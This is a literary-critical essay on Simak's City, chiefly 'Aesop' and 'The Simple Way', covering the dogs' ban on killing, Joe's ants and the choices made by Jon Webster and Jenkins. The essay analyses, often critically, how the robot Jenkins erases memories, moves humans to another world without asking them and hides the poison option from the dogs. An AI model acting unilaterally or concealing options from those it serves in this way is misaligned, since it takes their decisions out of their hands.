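# Clifford D. Simak's "Aesop" and "The Simple Way": robots, dogs and ants as heirs to the Earth

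## How humans came to leave the Earth to the dogs

"Aesop" (1947) and "The Simple Way" (1951) are the last two of the eight linked science-fiction stories in Clifford D. Simak's *City* (1952). They take place thousands of years from now, on an Earth where hardly any humans remain and talking dogs have built a civilization that forbids killing. Jenkins, a robot who was once a human family's butler, looks after the dogs. In "Aesop" the main danger to them is the last free humans, and in "The Simple Way" it is ants.

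Simak (1904–1988) was an American newspaperman who spent most of his working life in Minneapolis and published science fiction from 1931 on. He liked to set his stories in the rural Wisconsin where he grew up. *City* remains his best known work, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D*.

### Eight stories and their dog editors

The first seven stories appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* between May 1944 and December 1947, the month of "Aesop". According to the Gnome Press bibliography's entry *City*, the eighth appeared in *Fantastic Adventures* in January 1951 as "The Trouble with Ants" and was renamed "The Simple Way" for the book. Some summaries get this history wrong, including a reader's review by D. Cloyce Smith that puts all eight stories in *Astounding* in the 1940s. Robert J. Ewald's *When the Fires Burn High and the Wind Is from the North* (2006) gives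 the correct account and adds that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, did not like the idea of ants inheriting the Earth. Some later editions include a ninth story, "Epilog", which Simak wrote in 1973.

Simak joined the eight stories into one book by adding a preface and, before each story, a set of Notes, all supposedly written by dogs. The dog editor presents the stories as a legend that families have told by the fire for centuries. The pups who hear it ask questions such as "What is Man?" and "What is a war?", and their elders can offer only theories. Because their supposed readers will not have met the idea of murder, the Notes define it as a process, usually violent, by which one living thing destroys another.

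Three scholars do most of the arguing. Bounce thinks the city is an impossible concept. The dogs' economists and sociologists agree, saying that no creature with a nervous system fine enough to produce a civilization could survive at such close quarters. Rover considers the first tale nearly pure myth. Tige, almost alone, believes that humans really existed, which the human reader knows to be true. Tige's evidence includes a fragment of an old book of animal fables titled *Aesop*, which is also the title of the seventh tale. The dogs don't recognize the word, and Tige's colleagues reject the inference that the book's author was human, though they have no better explanation.

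Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, points out that the dog scholars believe that dogs invented robots, because robots serve so perfectly as a dog's hands. He compares this to the human creationist's belief that the universe exists for humanity's sake. The dogs have inherited some of humanity's conceit along with the Earth. But the scholars' commentary dates from 1952, so someone who read "Aesop" in a magazine in 1947 did not know that the dogs would one day argue that humans had never existed.

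### The Websters, Jenkins and the first talking dog

The six earlier tales follow one family, the Websters, who leave the city for a country house and stay there for generations. In "Census" (September 1944), the aged Thomas Webster asks the family's robot, Jenkins, how long he has been carrying drinks to the family, and Jenkins replies, "Your father, sir. And his father before him."

"Census" also introduces the first talking dog. Richard Grant, a census taker, is resting by a spring when a small black dog runs up chasing a squirrel, says "Hi" and gives his name as Nathaniel. Thomas's son Bruce Webster gave him speech. *Post-dog tales about human extinction* (Sýkora, 2021) explains Bruce's idea that dogs lack two things that made humans civilized: "but for speech and hands, we might be dogs and dogs be men". Throat surgery lets the dogs speak, and special lenses let them read. Simak is vague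 about how later generations gain the ability to speak. Kelly calls the process Lamarckian, meaning that the pups seem to inherit the changes a surgeon made to their parents.

The dogs' gentle society depends on robot servants, who act as their hands. By the time of the sixth tale, "Hobbies" (1946), each dog has a small robot, and factories run by robots make more as the dogs need them. In that tale, a robot named Shadow reports his dog, Ebenezer, to Jenkins for chasing rabbits when he should be at his duties. Jenkins takes the dog's side and says that Shadow is neither Ebenezer's mentor nor his conscience, nor even an individual, only a pair of hands. Shadow resents his role and threatens to run off to the wild robots, whom humans left behind without masters and who now live in camps and build machines for purposes nobody else understands.

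Bruce Webster wanted companions for humanity, so he planned a double civilization in which people and dogs would go forward together, each seeing what the other missed. Grant also told Nathaniel to pass down to the pups the instruction that dogs should carry on as though they were men. A thousand years later, the dogs still repeat it.

Humans had left the Earth by then. In "Desertion" (1944), Kent Fowler, a scientist on Jupiter, has been sending out men in the bodies of Lopers, a native species able to live on the surface, and none has come back. Fowler has himself and his old dog, Towser, converted too, and discovers that a Loper's senses and mind are so much richer than a human's that changing back would be a severe loss. The two can now speak by telepathy, and both refuse to return, Towser because it would turn him "back into a dog" and Fowler because it would turn him "back into a man".

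Fowler does return, five years later, in "Paradise" (1946), because he thinks the rest of humanity ought to know. Tyler Webster, the head of the world government, fears that the news will finish the human race and tries to suppress it. He might have succeeded, since words cannot convey what being a Loper is like. But a mutant named Joe completes a method, devised by the Martian philosopher Juwain, for grasping another person's viewpoint from within, and releases it to the public more or less for amusement. The mutants are solitary, very intelligent, telepathic humans with no loyalty to the rest of humanity. Joe has also meddled with an anthill, which matters later. Once people can feel what Fowler means, most of them leave for Jupiter.

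Most humans leave the Earth by choice, for something they prefer, and the dogs inherit it. The open question in "Hobbies" is what to do about the few humans who stayed.

### Five thousand people in Geneva

About a thousand years after the departure, those few number 5,000, and all of them live in Geneva. Robots still run machines that once provided for millions, so anyone can have anything by asking for it. Money, crime and government have disappeared because there is no longer any reason for them, and religion and the family have gone too. Jon Webster, who is nearly sixty, has spent twenty years on a history of the city that he knows no one will read. In it he explains that the people who stayed tried at first to continue the work of humanity, but they were too few and lacked the skills. Juwain's philosophy made matters worse, because it made them be honest with themselves when they needed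 some false courage to overlook the obstacles. Fletcher Vredenburgh, in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, quotes the verdict: "Man gave up trying. Man enjoyed himself."

They now have hobbies. One man invents drinks, and another goes around with a troop of robots, begging his neighbours to let him remodel their houses. Webster's former partner, Sara, paints pictures nobody wants. Early in the story she comes to say goodbye because she has decided to take the Sleep, suspended animation with dreams made to order, and wake in some better century.

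Webster's research leads him last to a small vault under the old seat of government. It holds a switch, a wheel and some dials, and his ancient map labels it only "defence". Its builders made it a thousand years earlier, when the brotherhood of peoples was still shaky and people still remembered war, even after ten centuries of peace. No one ever used it. Webster doesn't know what it does, and leaves it alone.

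Sara's painting of the Webster house makes Webster wonder about the place. He calls it on a viewing machine, and Jenkins answers the first call there in almost a thousand years. Webster visits and finds that the dogs are befriending the wild animals. A wolf they fed through the winter has just offered the dog Ebenezer its rabbit, then taken it back because it was hungry. The dogs also spend their days listening for cobblies, predatory creatures from other worlds that dogs can sense and humans cannot. Ebenezer sees Webster as God and is too overcome to move until Webster lifts him onto his lap. Later that evening, Ebenezer cures the warts on Webster's hand by brushing them with his nose.

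That night Jenkins tells Webster that he isn't enough for the dogs. He is only a kind of mentor, and they need humans. The dogs are building something kinder than human civilization, but slowly, with little technology and no practical goal. They are groping after truth "in a direction that man passed by without a second glance". Humans could lead them, though Jenkins finds it hard to say whether they would do it well. Webster objects that humans might take charge again, dismiss what the dogs do as impractical, and use the robots' mechanical skill to rebuild the past, with dogs and robots on their knees. Jenkins sees no difficulty in this. He answers that dogs and robots were servants before, and that humans are wise and know best.

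Webster thanks him, and has his answer. He returns to Geneva, goes down to the vault and throws the switch. When he comes up, a grey metallic surface has covered the sky. It was designed as a defence against enemies, but it also traps the people inside. Webster stirs the ashes of the map and his notebooks, twenty years of work, in his fireplace until nobody could tell what they had been. Outside, people are running in the street, furious that they can't leave a city they hadn't cared to leave for centuries. He walks up the hill to the place where Sara sleeps. She has reserved the chamber next to hers for him, and he takes it, but wants no dreams. When the robot attendant asks how long he wants to stay, Webster says for ever, because if he named a thousand years he might wake, regret what he had done and go down to undo it.

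### Webster's argument

Simak scatters the reasoning over several scenes. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The dogs are making a civilization unlike the human one, and it may turn out better.
2. Dogs and robots will obey any human who offers to lead them.
3. Humans still believe that their own species is the only one that matters, and would lead accordingly.
4. So if humans can reach the dogs, the dogs' civilization will sooner or later become a copy of the human one.
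5. The dogs therefore need a barrier that does not depend on human good will.

The claim about obedience is the best supported, since Jenkins proves it while pleading for the opposite conclusion. When Webster describes servitude to him, he welcomes it. This also makes Geneva's idleness less reassuring than it looks. Although its 5,000 people cannot finish a hobby, they would be a threat without conquering anything, because they would be obeyed as soon as they turned up.

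The belief about human nature is less well supported. Webster thinks that people have lost their old abilities and kept their old vices, above all the conviction that they are the kings of creation, yet nobody in Geneva has tried to rule anything for a thousand years. The best evidence for his view is probably his own behavior. He is the first human to visit the dogs in centuries and comes with only affection for them, but during that one conversation he is already thinking that it is time for humans to intervene again.

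Critics describe his motive differently. In Ewald's reading, he decides that his species is no longer worthy to lead, and Ewald quotes his thought that the dogs' new path "must not be tainted by the stale breath of man's thinking". Vredenburgh argues that the remaining humans, however benign, cannot safely share a world with the dogs. Both motives are in the text, but the danger is the stronger reason. Even a worthy human would do nearly as much harm, because the dogs would worship him all the more.

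The obvious objection to all this is that Webster asks no one. He shuts in 5,000 people who have done nothing to the dogs, along with the sleepers, including Sara, who expected to wake to a wider choice of life than the one they left. He doesn't ask the dogs either, though he has just heard from Jenkins that they want humans back. Asking the city would have revealed the switch, and one determined objector could then have undone everything. The dogs' answer would have been worth little because they took him for a god. He had also concluded that if he went from door to door about his history, his neighbours would understand him perfectly and do nothing. These are reasons to expect a useless answer, but they don't give him the authority to act without asking.

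He seems to feel this, because he allows an exception. If the people of Geneva can break out, he thinks, they will have earned the right to rule the world again. This conflicts with everything else he believes, though it sounds fair. If human leadership would spoil the dogs' civilization, leadership by humans vigorous enough to break the seal would spoil it faster. The exception makes sense only if strength and ingenuity give people a right to rule, which is the way of thinking he wants to keep away from the dogs. He has also burnt the one document that would have helped anyone get out.

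His last thought before sleeping is that the dogs will go on telling stories in which man is a god, and that this is for the best, because a god can do no wrong. In the Notes on "Hobbies", the dog editor partly confirms this, describing man as winning something like divinity by sacrificing himself, but does not mention the 5,000 others he sacrificed at the same time.

### The people outside the seal

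The plan also failed to achieve its own aim, because of an oversight. Webster and Sara had a son, Tom, who seldom came to the city. He and some friends lived in the woods with bows and arrows and a sack of salt. Sara thought it had done him good and said he looked like a wolf, lean and bright-eyed. Webster thought of Tom while sitting in the old house and was briefly encouraged, but then dismissed his son's way of life as one more hobby.

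In "Aesop" Jenkins remembers that Tom's band, which Webster forgot, was outside the city playing at cavemen on the day it closed. They had no city to go back to, so they and their descendants lived as cavemen for a thousand years, until Jenkins and the dogs found the descendants and brought them home to the Webster house. Coats (2019), in *City by Clifford D. Simak*, puts some five thousand years between "Hobbies" and "Aesop". By the end of that time the dogs have forgotten the word "man". They call these people websters, with a small *w*, and think they are just another kind of animal.

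## The dogs' ban on killing, and why Jenkins takes the humans away

The dogs' law, the Canons, forbids anyone to take a life, and it applies to the websters as well as the wolves, bears and squirrels. By the time of "Aesop" the animals can talk, even the caves and dens have lights, and the dogs have brought everyone together in a Brotherhood of Beasts.

### Feeding stations and wardens

Carnivores can't obey such a law unless somebody feeds them, so the dogs run feeding stations stocked with a meat substitute, which Vredenburgh's Black Gate review describes as vat-grown. They also send out robot doctors, and wardens who stop poaching. A robot could run any of the stations, but Peter, a young webster, asked for the job at one of them because he was tired of having nothing to do. (Kelly, in Black Gate, calls the human attendants mutants, but Peter is an ordinary human.)

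Early in the story a wolf and a bear meet under an oak and discuss some odd killings in which nobody ate the body. The wolf calls them symbolic, an idea he picked up from the psychology the dogs teach. The bear thinks this is going too far. He says animals kill out of hunger or hatred and nobody will catch him killing something he isn't going to eat, then quickly adds that he doesn't kill anything.

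The wolf complains that the substitute may be as nourishing as meat but doesn't taste like it. When the bear asks how he knows, he stammers, then credits his grandfather, whom he calls an old rascal who killed a deer now and then when there were fewer wardens. The bear says he has been watching some trout in a creek and thinking how easily he could scoop out a couple. He adds that he never has, and the wolf agrees that of course he hasn't.

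The bear admits to occasionally turning over a stone and licking up an ant or two. The wolf supposes that insects don't count, but the bear tells him that the Canons protect all life. The wolf piously agrees, then points out that the dogs are working on a better flea powder, even though fleas are also alive.

It is a good argument, because the Canons make no exception for insects, yet the dogs who enforce them are prepared to break them to stop an itch, while the wolf has to give up venison. But by the time of the last tale, according to Ewald's summary in Simak Bibliography's *The Simple Way*, the dogs have practised no killing for five thousand years, "not even a flea". Archie, a raccoon in that story, hopes that someone will learn to reason with fleas, or settle them on a reservation and feed them there. Meanwhile, he jumps in the river to get them off, and considers it their bad luck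 if a few drown.

In "Aesop", the animals seem to behave mostly because they have food and the wardens are watching, rather than because they have changed. On a night walk, Jenkins, whose new body lets him sense other minds, passes a weasel that is remembering the days when weasels ate mice. It wants blood but holds back for fear of the dogs and of the thousand eyes that watch for killers. An owl on a branch is thinking about murder, and a sleeping bear dreams of honey, fish and ants. Peter says that nobody can hide in the woods any more because too many animals would tell.

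The squirrel in the story is truly horrified by killing, but squirrels gain the most from the ban, while predators have to give something up. Archie, a raccoon, is better evidence of a real change. He is an outlaw with winter coming on, and he dares not go near a feeding station. He plans to live as raccoons did before the dogs came, and he thinks of berries, corn, roots, acorns and wild grapes. Real raccoons also eat frogs, crayfish and eggs. Archie has already broken with the dogs and could hardly be in worse trouble, yet he doesn't think of meat. After five thousand more years, a ban that began with policing seems to have become habit.

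### Too many rabbits

The ban leads to overpopulation even when every animal obeys it. Jenkins lists too many rabbits, because the foxes and wolves may not chase them, and too many deer, mice, squirrels, porcupines and bears. The dogs have ended violent death, which used to keep the numbers down, and the robot doctors have largely ended death from disease and injury. Jenkins reflects that humans never had this problem because they killed whatever got in their way.

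The dog Joshua, a scientist, fears that overcrowding will set off a wave of crime and put the animals back where they started. This suggests that he too thinks the peace depends on supply. His solution is to look for more room, and he has found some by accident while looking for the past.

Joshua suspects that Jenkins, who is 7,000 years old, confuses his memories with old robot tales. Joshua and his robot, Ichabod, wanted to travel back in time to check the stories of a family of websters and a closed dome beyond the sea. They tested the idea in forty ways and concluded that there is no past to visit. Anyone who travels back arrives in another world, with the same hills and rivers but a different history.

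Joshua explains that the inhabitants of each world always live in the same second and move along with it, although people wrongly think they pass through one second after another. The second behind them belongs to the next world in the chain, so they have not already lived through it. Jenkins compares this to a log drifting down a river, where the banks change but the water around the log is always the same. Joshua more or less accepts the comparison. He starts to calculate how many worlds Jenkins's lifetime alone must correspond to if they are a second apart: 7,000 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60, or about 220 billion.

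Simak offers little physics to support this discovery, but the dogs learn from it where the cobblies live. It also means that nobody can ever go back to check whether Jenkins is telling the truth. The cobblies may not occupy every world, so the dogs could send their surplus population to one without them, once they work out how to cross.

By the time of "The Simple Way", the dogs can cross to other worlds, and they hold a lottery to decide which animals have to go. They gently explain that the Earth can't hold everyone, that a lottery is the best way to choose, and that the other worlds are much like this one, perhaps with an oak where this one has a chestnut. But going is compulsory, and the wardens are after Archie because he ran away when his number came up. The scheme kills nobody and is certainly kinder than leaving wolves to limit the population, but it sends innocent animals away from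 home for good, for the sake of those who stay.

### What Jenkins made the others forget

Jenkins has changed what two species remember. When he and the dogs brought the cavemen from Europe to the Webster house, he took away their weapons and then tried to make them forget the idea of weapons. He taught them again to read, sing and think. He re-edited the books he could make safe and burned the rest, so that the cavemen would not read about war, hatred or history, which he considers hatred.

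The dogs also had to forget what humans were. At first they knew the newcomers were human, and they built houses for them and thought they were gods. On winter nights they told stories about the day when man would come back, pat them on the head and tell them they had been good and faithful servants. Jenkins thought this was wrong, because the dogs were doing better than men had ever done. For years he suppressed the legends and clouded the memories, until the dogs thought of humans only as websters.

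Jenkins believes he is keeping faith with Jon Webster, who sealed Geneva for the dogs' sake. He almost tells Joshua that the Websters gave the dogs speech, but stops himself and silently assures Webster that he has not betrayed him. Yet Webster went to sleep content that the dogs would go on telling stories in which man was a god, and Jenkins has destroyed the tradition Webster hoped would last.

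I think Jenkins's policy nevertheless suits Webster's purpose better than Webster's own wish did.

 A god shut away in Geneva can't give orders, but once real humans were living among the dogs, worship would have led to obedience.

Jenkins sometimes feels like a traitor for what he did, and spends bitter nights in his rocking chair wondering whether he had the right and whether the Websters would have liked it. He also can't warn anyone without giving away the secret that has been forgotten. He tells Joshua to look after the websters and above all to watch them, but he can't explain why, so he pretends that his mind is wandering.

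In the Notes, the dog scholar Tige argues that this deliberate forgetting explains why no historical evidence of humans survives. He also suspects that it was less unselfish than Jenkins supposed and served to save the dogs' dignity. A scene in "The Simple Way" supports Tige's suspicion. The wild robot Andrew tells Homer, the dogs' spokesman, that the websters taught dogs to talk, and Homer stiffens and insists that dogs taught themselves. Jenkins would partly agree with Tige, since he wants the dogs to be proud and thinks they couldn't be if they knew they had once been pets. But the forgetting was incomplete. The dog editor observes that somebody must have kept telling the stories, since the dogs still argue about them.

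### Peter's stick and the cobbly

The trouble starts before any human has done anything wrong. In the opening scene, a cobbly, a shadowy creature with tentacles on its ears, arrives from another world and drools when it senses so much life that may not be able to run fast or hide well. It is responsible for the odd killings, in which animals drop dead without bleeding and the doctors can find nothing the matter with them.

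At his feeding station, Peter is whittling a straight stick. He has tied a cord to both ends of a springy branch and found that it throws sticks harder and farther than his arm can. He has no name for it, and when the squirrel asks what it is for, he can only say that it is a kind of game. The wolf asks for a demonstration, the squirrel picks a robin in a tree as the target, and Peter shoots it dead.

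Peter is appalled. He had never aimed at anything alive. The squirrel says it will tell Jenkins. The wolf offers to catch it when it comes down to cross the meadow, but Peter forbids this because one death is enough. He also refuses to run away. The wolf eats the robin to get rid of the evidence and says, with a feather still on his nose, that he and Peter are very much alike.

Jenkins knows what the squirrel is describing as soon as it mentions the cord. He has Ichabod transfer his brain case to a new body, which the dogs had the wild robots build as a present for his 7,000th birthday. He had meant to save it for special occasions, but now he wants it for a walk over the hills to ask the mutants for help, since they are also descended from humans and are far cleverer than he is.

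The mutants' castle is empty and thick with dust. Behind one of the inner doors Jenkins finds a yellow desert under a blue sun, and realizes that the mutants left the Earth long ago without telling anyone. He leaves knowing that it is up to him to stop the humans from interfering with the dogs' work. He has already concluded that humans and dogs can't share the Earth when he sees the clash between a human and the cobbly, which gives him a way to act. In Vredenburgh's account, the clash is what convinces him.

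Peter is on his way to confess to Jenkins when the cobbly kills the wolf travelling with him. His first arrow passes through the cobbly's face, the second slows and drops, and the bow snaps when he draws harder for the third. He then walks toward the cobbly with his bare hands, hating it. The cobbly has never met such hatred, and it backs away in terror, searching its mind for the way home. Jenkins arrives in time to sense and learn the formula it finds, a mix of words, symbols and thought. The cobbly thinks the formula through and disappears.

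A week later all the websters in the world, a few hundred people, gather for their annual picnic. Jenkins tells them he has a new game in which they must hold on to their baskets, bows and arrows, watch him, and try to guess what he is thinking. He opens his mind to theirs and runs through the formula. A girl asks, disappointed, whether that is all, but there is now a daisy where another flower had been, and a meadow that wasn't there before. Jenkins has packed his basket with seeds, and he will soon have to tell the others to save some of the lunch.

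### What one bow proves

Jenkins has sometimes wondered whether humanity took a wrong turning in its savage days. The websters get a second start, with no weapons and no record of war, and one of them still makes a bow. Jenkins concludes that humans have only one road and will invent the bow whatever anybody does.

Peter's case alone shows that forgetting weapons doesn't make people safe, because he could not have made one if weapons came only from tradition. It is much weaker evidence about what humans will do with weapons. Peter was playing, the squirrel chose the target, and Peter stopped the wolf when it proposed a deliberate killing, but nobody in the story tells Jenkins this.

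The dates also give Jenkins's case little support. Tom's descendants were cavemen for only the first thousand of the roughly five thousand years since "Hobbies". The websters then apparently lived without weapons for about four thousand years, or some 160 generations, before Peter killed one robin by accident, and someone less frightened than Jenkins might have considered that a success.

Other creatures on the hill also want to kill, and the weasel wants to far more than Peter does. The dogs feed and watch the weasels, and they punish individual killers. Jenkins decides that punishing Peter is not enough because any other human could do what he did, though the same reasoning applies to wolves.

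Jenkins does have a reason for treating humans differently. A wolf can't improve its teeth, but a human who has made a bow can make a better one and show others how. Jenkins expects this to lead to the atomic bomb and the long-range rocket. Simak published the story two years after Hiroshima, and Vredenburgh quotes his later remark that he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". Wardens can control a weasel, but they might not keep up with humans who are developing new weapons, and an animal society that has forgotten how to fight could not recover if the wardens failed. This argument from caution is better than Jenkins's claim to know what humans are bound to do.

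Sýkora reads "Aesop" as saying that humans naturally solve their problems by killing, and that sending them to another world is a compromise that lets them repeat their history there. The robin's death doesn't fit this reading, because it solved nothing. The fight with the cobbly fits better, because Peter wants to kill it and nobody taught him to. But the cobbly had just killed his friend, and it had been killing defenceless animals for some time. The dogs had listened for cobblies for thousands of years and still could not keep this one out. Peter's hatred drove it off. Jenkins is about to rid the Earth of the one trait that has just protected it, and he doesn't consider what will happen when the next cobbly comes.

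Jenkins does notice Peter's courage, which he thinks would be enough to take on hell itself. Canavan (2016) argues in *After Humanity* that *City* has an underlying humanism that contradicts its anti-human surface. Jenkins's behaviour supports this, since he still loves some members of the species he condemns. He offers to teach Peter to make stronger bowstrings and steel arrowheads, and when he takes the websters away, he goes with them.

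Like Jon Webster, though, Jenkins asks nobody first. The websters think they are playing a game. The inhabitants of the other worlds have no say either, although nothing in the Canons limits the protection of life to one Earth. Jenkins expects the humans to deal with any cobblies they meet as humans usually do, and he asks the Lord to help the cobblies. According to Coats, Jenkins stays in the other world for five thousand years, and Ewald's summary in the Simak Bibliography has the humans disappearing four thousand years before Jenkins returns. On those figures, the humans survived there for about a thousand years.

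## Joe's ants and the poison Jenkins keeps from the dogs

By the time of "The Simple Way", the free humans are gone. The dogs face a new danger from ants, descended from a colony whose anthill the mutant Joe heated for fun about twelve thousand years earlier.

Simak describes the anthill in "Census". Richard Grant, the census taker who met the first talking dog, hears about Joe from an old farmer named Dave Baxter. Joe turns up now and then to mend the farm machinery and leaves without waiting for thanks. He did the same in Baxter's grandfather's day and hasn't aged since. The grandfather claimed to have seen a glass house that Joe built for some ants and kept warm in winter, but Baxter doesn't believe it, because he considers his grandfather the biggest liar in the country. That night two boys from the farm tell Grant that they have found the glass house and that the ants have carts.

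Grant finds ants in harness, hauling seeds and bits of insects along little roads in the grass. Their hill has chimneys "that belched tiny, acrid puffs of smoke that told of smelting ores", a line of Simak's quoted in Vredenburgh's Black Gate review.

### Why the winter mattered

Joe, who is 163 and considers himself barely an adolescent, tells Grant he had wondered why ants built an almost perfect society and then stopped advancing. He blamed hunger and winter. Finding food left the ants no time for anything else, and he believed that a colony that goes dormant forgets what it knew and starts from nothing every spring, so it can't learn from its mistakes. (Real colonies forget less than this, because the queen and many of the workers live through the winter.) To solve both problems, Joe fed the ants and heated their nest under a glass dome.

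Food gave the ants free time, but they needed memory to build on the previous year's work. Joe also built a couple of carts and left them at the nest. The ants took ten years to work out what the carts were for, which they could not have done if they had forgotten everything each winter. They later built the chimneys without any help.

The ants also stopped needing Joe. When Grant arrives, the dome is already broken and nobody has mended it, and Joe hasn't visited for almost fifteen years. Simak doesn't explain how the ants now survive the winter, but they can smelt ore, so they can presumably keep warm.

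Ordinary ants have lived in much the same way for millions of years, and Joe's ants took over the Earth because he ended that stability. Kelly, also in Black Gate, attributes the ants' success to their stability in their environment, which is true of ordinary ants but not of Joe's. Jenkins later did the opposite of what Joe had done when he took away the websters' memory of weapons, and Peter had to start again from the bow.

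### Joe's amusement and the Websters' plan

Grant assumes that Joe had a respectable motive, perhaps scientific curiosity, pity for a primitive form of life, or a belief that humans shouldn't have a monopoly on progress. Joe says curiosity is possible, though he hadn't thought of it. He did it to amuse himself, and the ants no longer amuse him. He has kept no notes. A few minutes later he gets up and lazily drags one foot through the colony, knocking over the chimneys and burying the carts.

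The Websters meant much better by the dogs, but Ewald says that in *Census* Bruce Webster was working on his partnership of people and dogs partly to ease his family's guilt. His grandfather Jerome, a surgeon, had been too afraid of leaving home to go to Mars and save the philosopher Juwain.

It probably matters more that the Websters' household stayed with the dogs. Bruce taught Nathaniel that a dog's thoughts were as good as a man's and perhaps a little better, and Jenkins looked after Nathaniel's descendants for thousands of years. Joe walked away from the ants, so they developed with no teacher and no reason to care about any other species. Grant, looking at the hill, already doubts that humans and ants could ever find common ground. Dogs had sat at human campfires since the Stone Age, but ants had no such history with humans.

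### The Building and the false fleas

Ten thousand years after "Hobbies", a dark mass stands on the horizon across the river from the Webster house. The animals call it the Building and use the name to frighten their young. According to the dogs' records, it was no larger than the Webster house a century ago. Ewald writes in a summary of "The Simple Way" in the Simak Bibliography that it now covers a township, which in the American Midwest means 36 square miles.

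Homer, the dogs' spokesman, expects the ants' building to cover the whole Earth in another thousand years, which leaves the dogs a good deal of time. He must be assuming that its growth will speed up, because it grew from almost nothing to six miles across in one century, and at that pace it would be only 66 miles across after ten more.

The dogs have seen robots working on the Building and suppose the wild robots are responsible for it. Homer becomes the first dog to enter their camp, where a dozen robots are working on a spaceship. One of them, Andrew, squats beside him and plays noughts and crosses against himself in the sand. He says he never wins because he is too clever for himself. Andrew tells Homer that ants are constructing the Building. Homer protests that ants are stupid, and Andrew says they no longer are.

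Andrew was built shortly before most humans left for Jupiter, and he knows the story of Joe. In his version, Joe smashed the dome as well as the hill, which spurred the ants' progress by forcing them to fight to keep what they had. Andrew calls it a well-aimed kick in the behind. He may be right about the effect, but that doesn't show that Joe intended it. In "Census", Joe seems bored with a toy, and Jenkins later dismisses the idea that even a mutant could have foreseen events twelve thousand years ahead.

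Andrew also says that some wild robots have heard a call to work on the Building, and that the others let them go because robots are free. Homer finds out by accident that the robots who go are not free.

The raccoon Archie has noticed tiny things running through the grass. He takes them for a new kind of flea, but when he holds one to his ear it makes a noise. His robot, Rufus, who had earlier fallen into an anthill, announces that he has heard the call and walks off towards the river. When the wardens later catch Archie stealing corn and bring him to Homer, one of the supposed fleas jumps off his nose and runs up the leg of Homer's robot, Hezekiah. The flea is a robot too. It drills through Hezekiah's casing, gets into his brain and closes the hole from inside. Homer puts Hezekiah under guard, expecting him to leave for the Building once the device has finished its work.

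The ants need these robots because they can't do the heavy work themselves. Homer sees that the dogs could stop the Building without hurting an ant by keeping the devices out of their own robots. He also sees that they haven't done so because they don't know how their robots work. The dogs have bred better corn and chestnuts, but none of them ever thought of making a better robot. With Hezekiah under guard, they at least have one to study, but nobody in the story mentions the idea again.

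### Nobody asks the ants

Simak says almost nothing about what the ants want. They have a goal that no dog, robot or human could understand, and the Building serves it somehow. The Building can't be a shelter, since ants already have their tunnels. The ants don't seem to hate the animals and don't kill any in the story, but they do take land and robots.

Homer first wants to talk to the ants, find out what they are after and reach some agreement. Nobody in the story tries to communicate with them, though Vredenburgh writes that nobody can. The dogs taught the other animals to talk but evidently left out the ants. Jenkins is best placed to try, because his new body can pick up the thoughts of a mouse in the grass, but he doesn't use this ability on the Building.

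The dogs give up the Earth without trying to negotiate with the ants, though an attempt might have failed. Ants may have no thoughts like a mouse's, and a species that has never needed to persuade anyone may not know what an offer is.

### What Jenkins asks Jon Webster

Jenkins now returns from the world where he took the websters, and where he has been alone for nearly four thousand years. The cobbly's formula worked in only one direction, and he walked the hills, homesick, until some new power brought the Webster house into view. He finds Archie hiding in it, hears about the ants and goes to Homer.

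Jenkins first says that ants have a right to put up buildings too, and he asks whether the dogs have nowhere else to go. Homer admits that they have plenty of other worlds. But Jenkins knows what leaving home is like, and he wants to help. He recalls that humans had a very simple way of dealing with ants. He scratches his metal chin, as the Websters used to do when they were thinking, but he can't remember the method.

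The same power that brought Jenkins home takes him into Geneva, which Jon Webster sealed ten thousand years ago and where everyone is asleep. Jenkins speaks straight to Webster's mind, because the fluid that keeps Webster alive also closes his mouth and ears. He reports that the dogs are doing well, then asks what people did when ants bothered them. Webster, amused, says that people poisoned the ants. They put a slow poison in sugar bait, so that the ants would live long enough to carry it home and it would kill many instead of two or three. Jenkins is silent for so long that Webster asks whether he is still there. Then Jenkins lets him go back to sleep.

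Ewald sees this as the typical human answer, "Exterminate the brutes!", from a species that knows only one way to deal with anyone who stands in its way. But Webster didn't know that the ants had a civilization. He was suggesting a remedy for a household pest, which was all Jenkins had asked about. Jenkins didn't tell him that these ants smelt metal and make robots, or that the dogs were in any trouble.

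Jenkins stands on a hilltop and considers poisoning the ants. That would take chemistry, which the dogs don't have. It would also mean killing, and nobody has killed for five thousand years. He decides that it is better to lose a world than to go back to killing. The story ends as he walks down the hill, thinking how disappointed Homer will be to learn that the websters didn't know what to do about ants.

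Simak doesn't show Jenkins telling the lie or the dogs leaving. According to Coats, the animals move to other dimensions and the wild robots go to the stars. In the Notes, the dog editor says that ants have held one of the known worlds for countless generations. If that world is the original Earth, he adds, the dogs have lost Geneva and the Webster house for good, and with them any hope of proving that humans existed.

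### Whether the dogs could have used the poison

Poisoning the ants would break the Canons. The flea powder in "Aesop" doesn't change this, since the dogs have given up killing even fleas, and creatures that can plan a city have, if anything, a stronger claim to protection. The dogs couldn't easily call the poisoning self-defence either, because the ants threaten their home, not their lives.

The flea powder, however, weakens the claim that the dogs couldn't have made the poison. The wolf in "Aesop" says they were working on a better powder, so they must already have had one. They or their robots once knew how to make an insecticide. They have lost that knowledge by the time of "The Simple Way", but Andrew has just tried to explain chemistry to Homer, who couldn't follow it. Robots who build spaceships could surely mix sugar with something deadly. The robots might have refused to help, but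 the dogs had about a thousand years to persuade them or to learn how to do it themselves.

Jenkins is also partly responsible for the dogs' ignorance. Andrew supposes that Jenkins taught them to fear the wild robots so that the dogs could start fresh, without the burden of human memories. Andrew thinks dogs and robots would both have gained if they had kept working together.

A better practical objection is that the bait might not have worked. Webster knew it as a remedy for ordinary ants, but Joe's ants can build a machine small enough to pass for a flea, and they might have recognized the bait as a trap.

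### Whether the dogs chose peace

Ewald credits the dogs with learning to solve their problems by moving away and giving up their property rights. They do move away, but Jenkins is the one who decides against poisoning the ants, and he keeps that option from the dogs. The dogs think their only choices are to leave or to let the Building crowd them out.

The dogs' gentleness is still real. When Homer lies by the fire wondering how to stop the ants, he thinks of talking, bargaining and leaving, but not of killing them. This shows how ingrained the habit of not killing is, but not whether he would refuse the poison if that meant giving up his home.

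A human in the same book does face that choice. In "Paradise", Tyler Webster wants to stop Kent Fowler from telling people about Jupiter. Alan Brown notes in a review for Reactor that only murder would have stopped Fowler, and that Tyler refused to be the first person in many years to kill. Tyler let Fowler live even though he knew how to kill him and thought the future of humanity depended on it. This is a clearer case of choosing nonviolence than anything the dogs do in "The Simple Way". It also counts against Ewald's view that humans know only one solution.

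### For and against the silence

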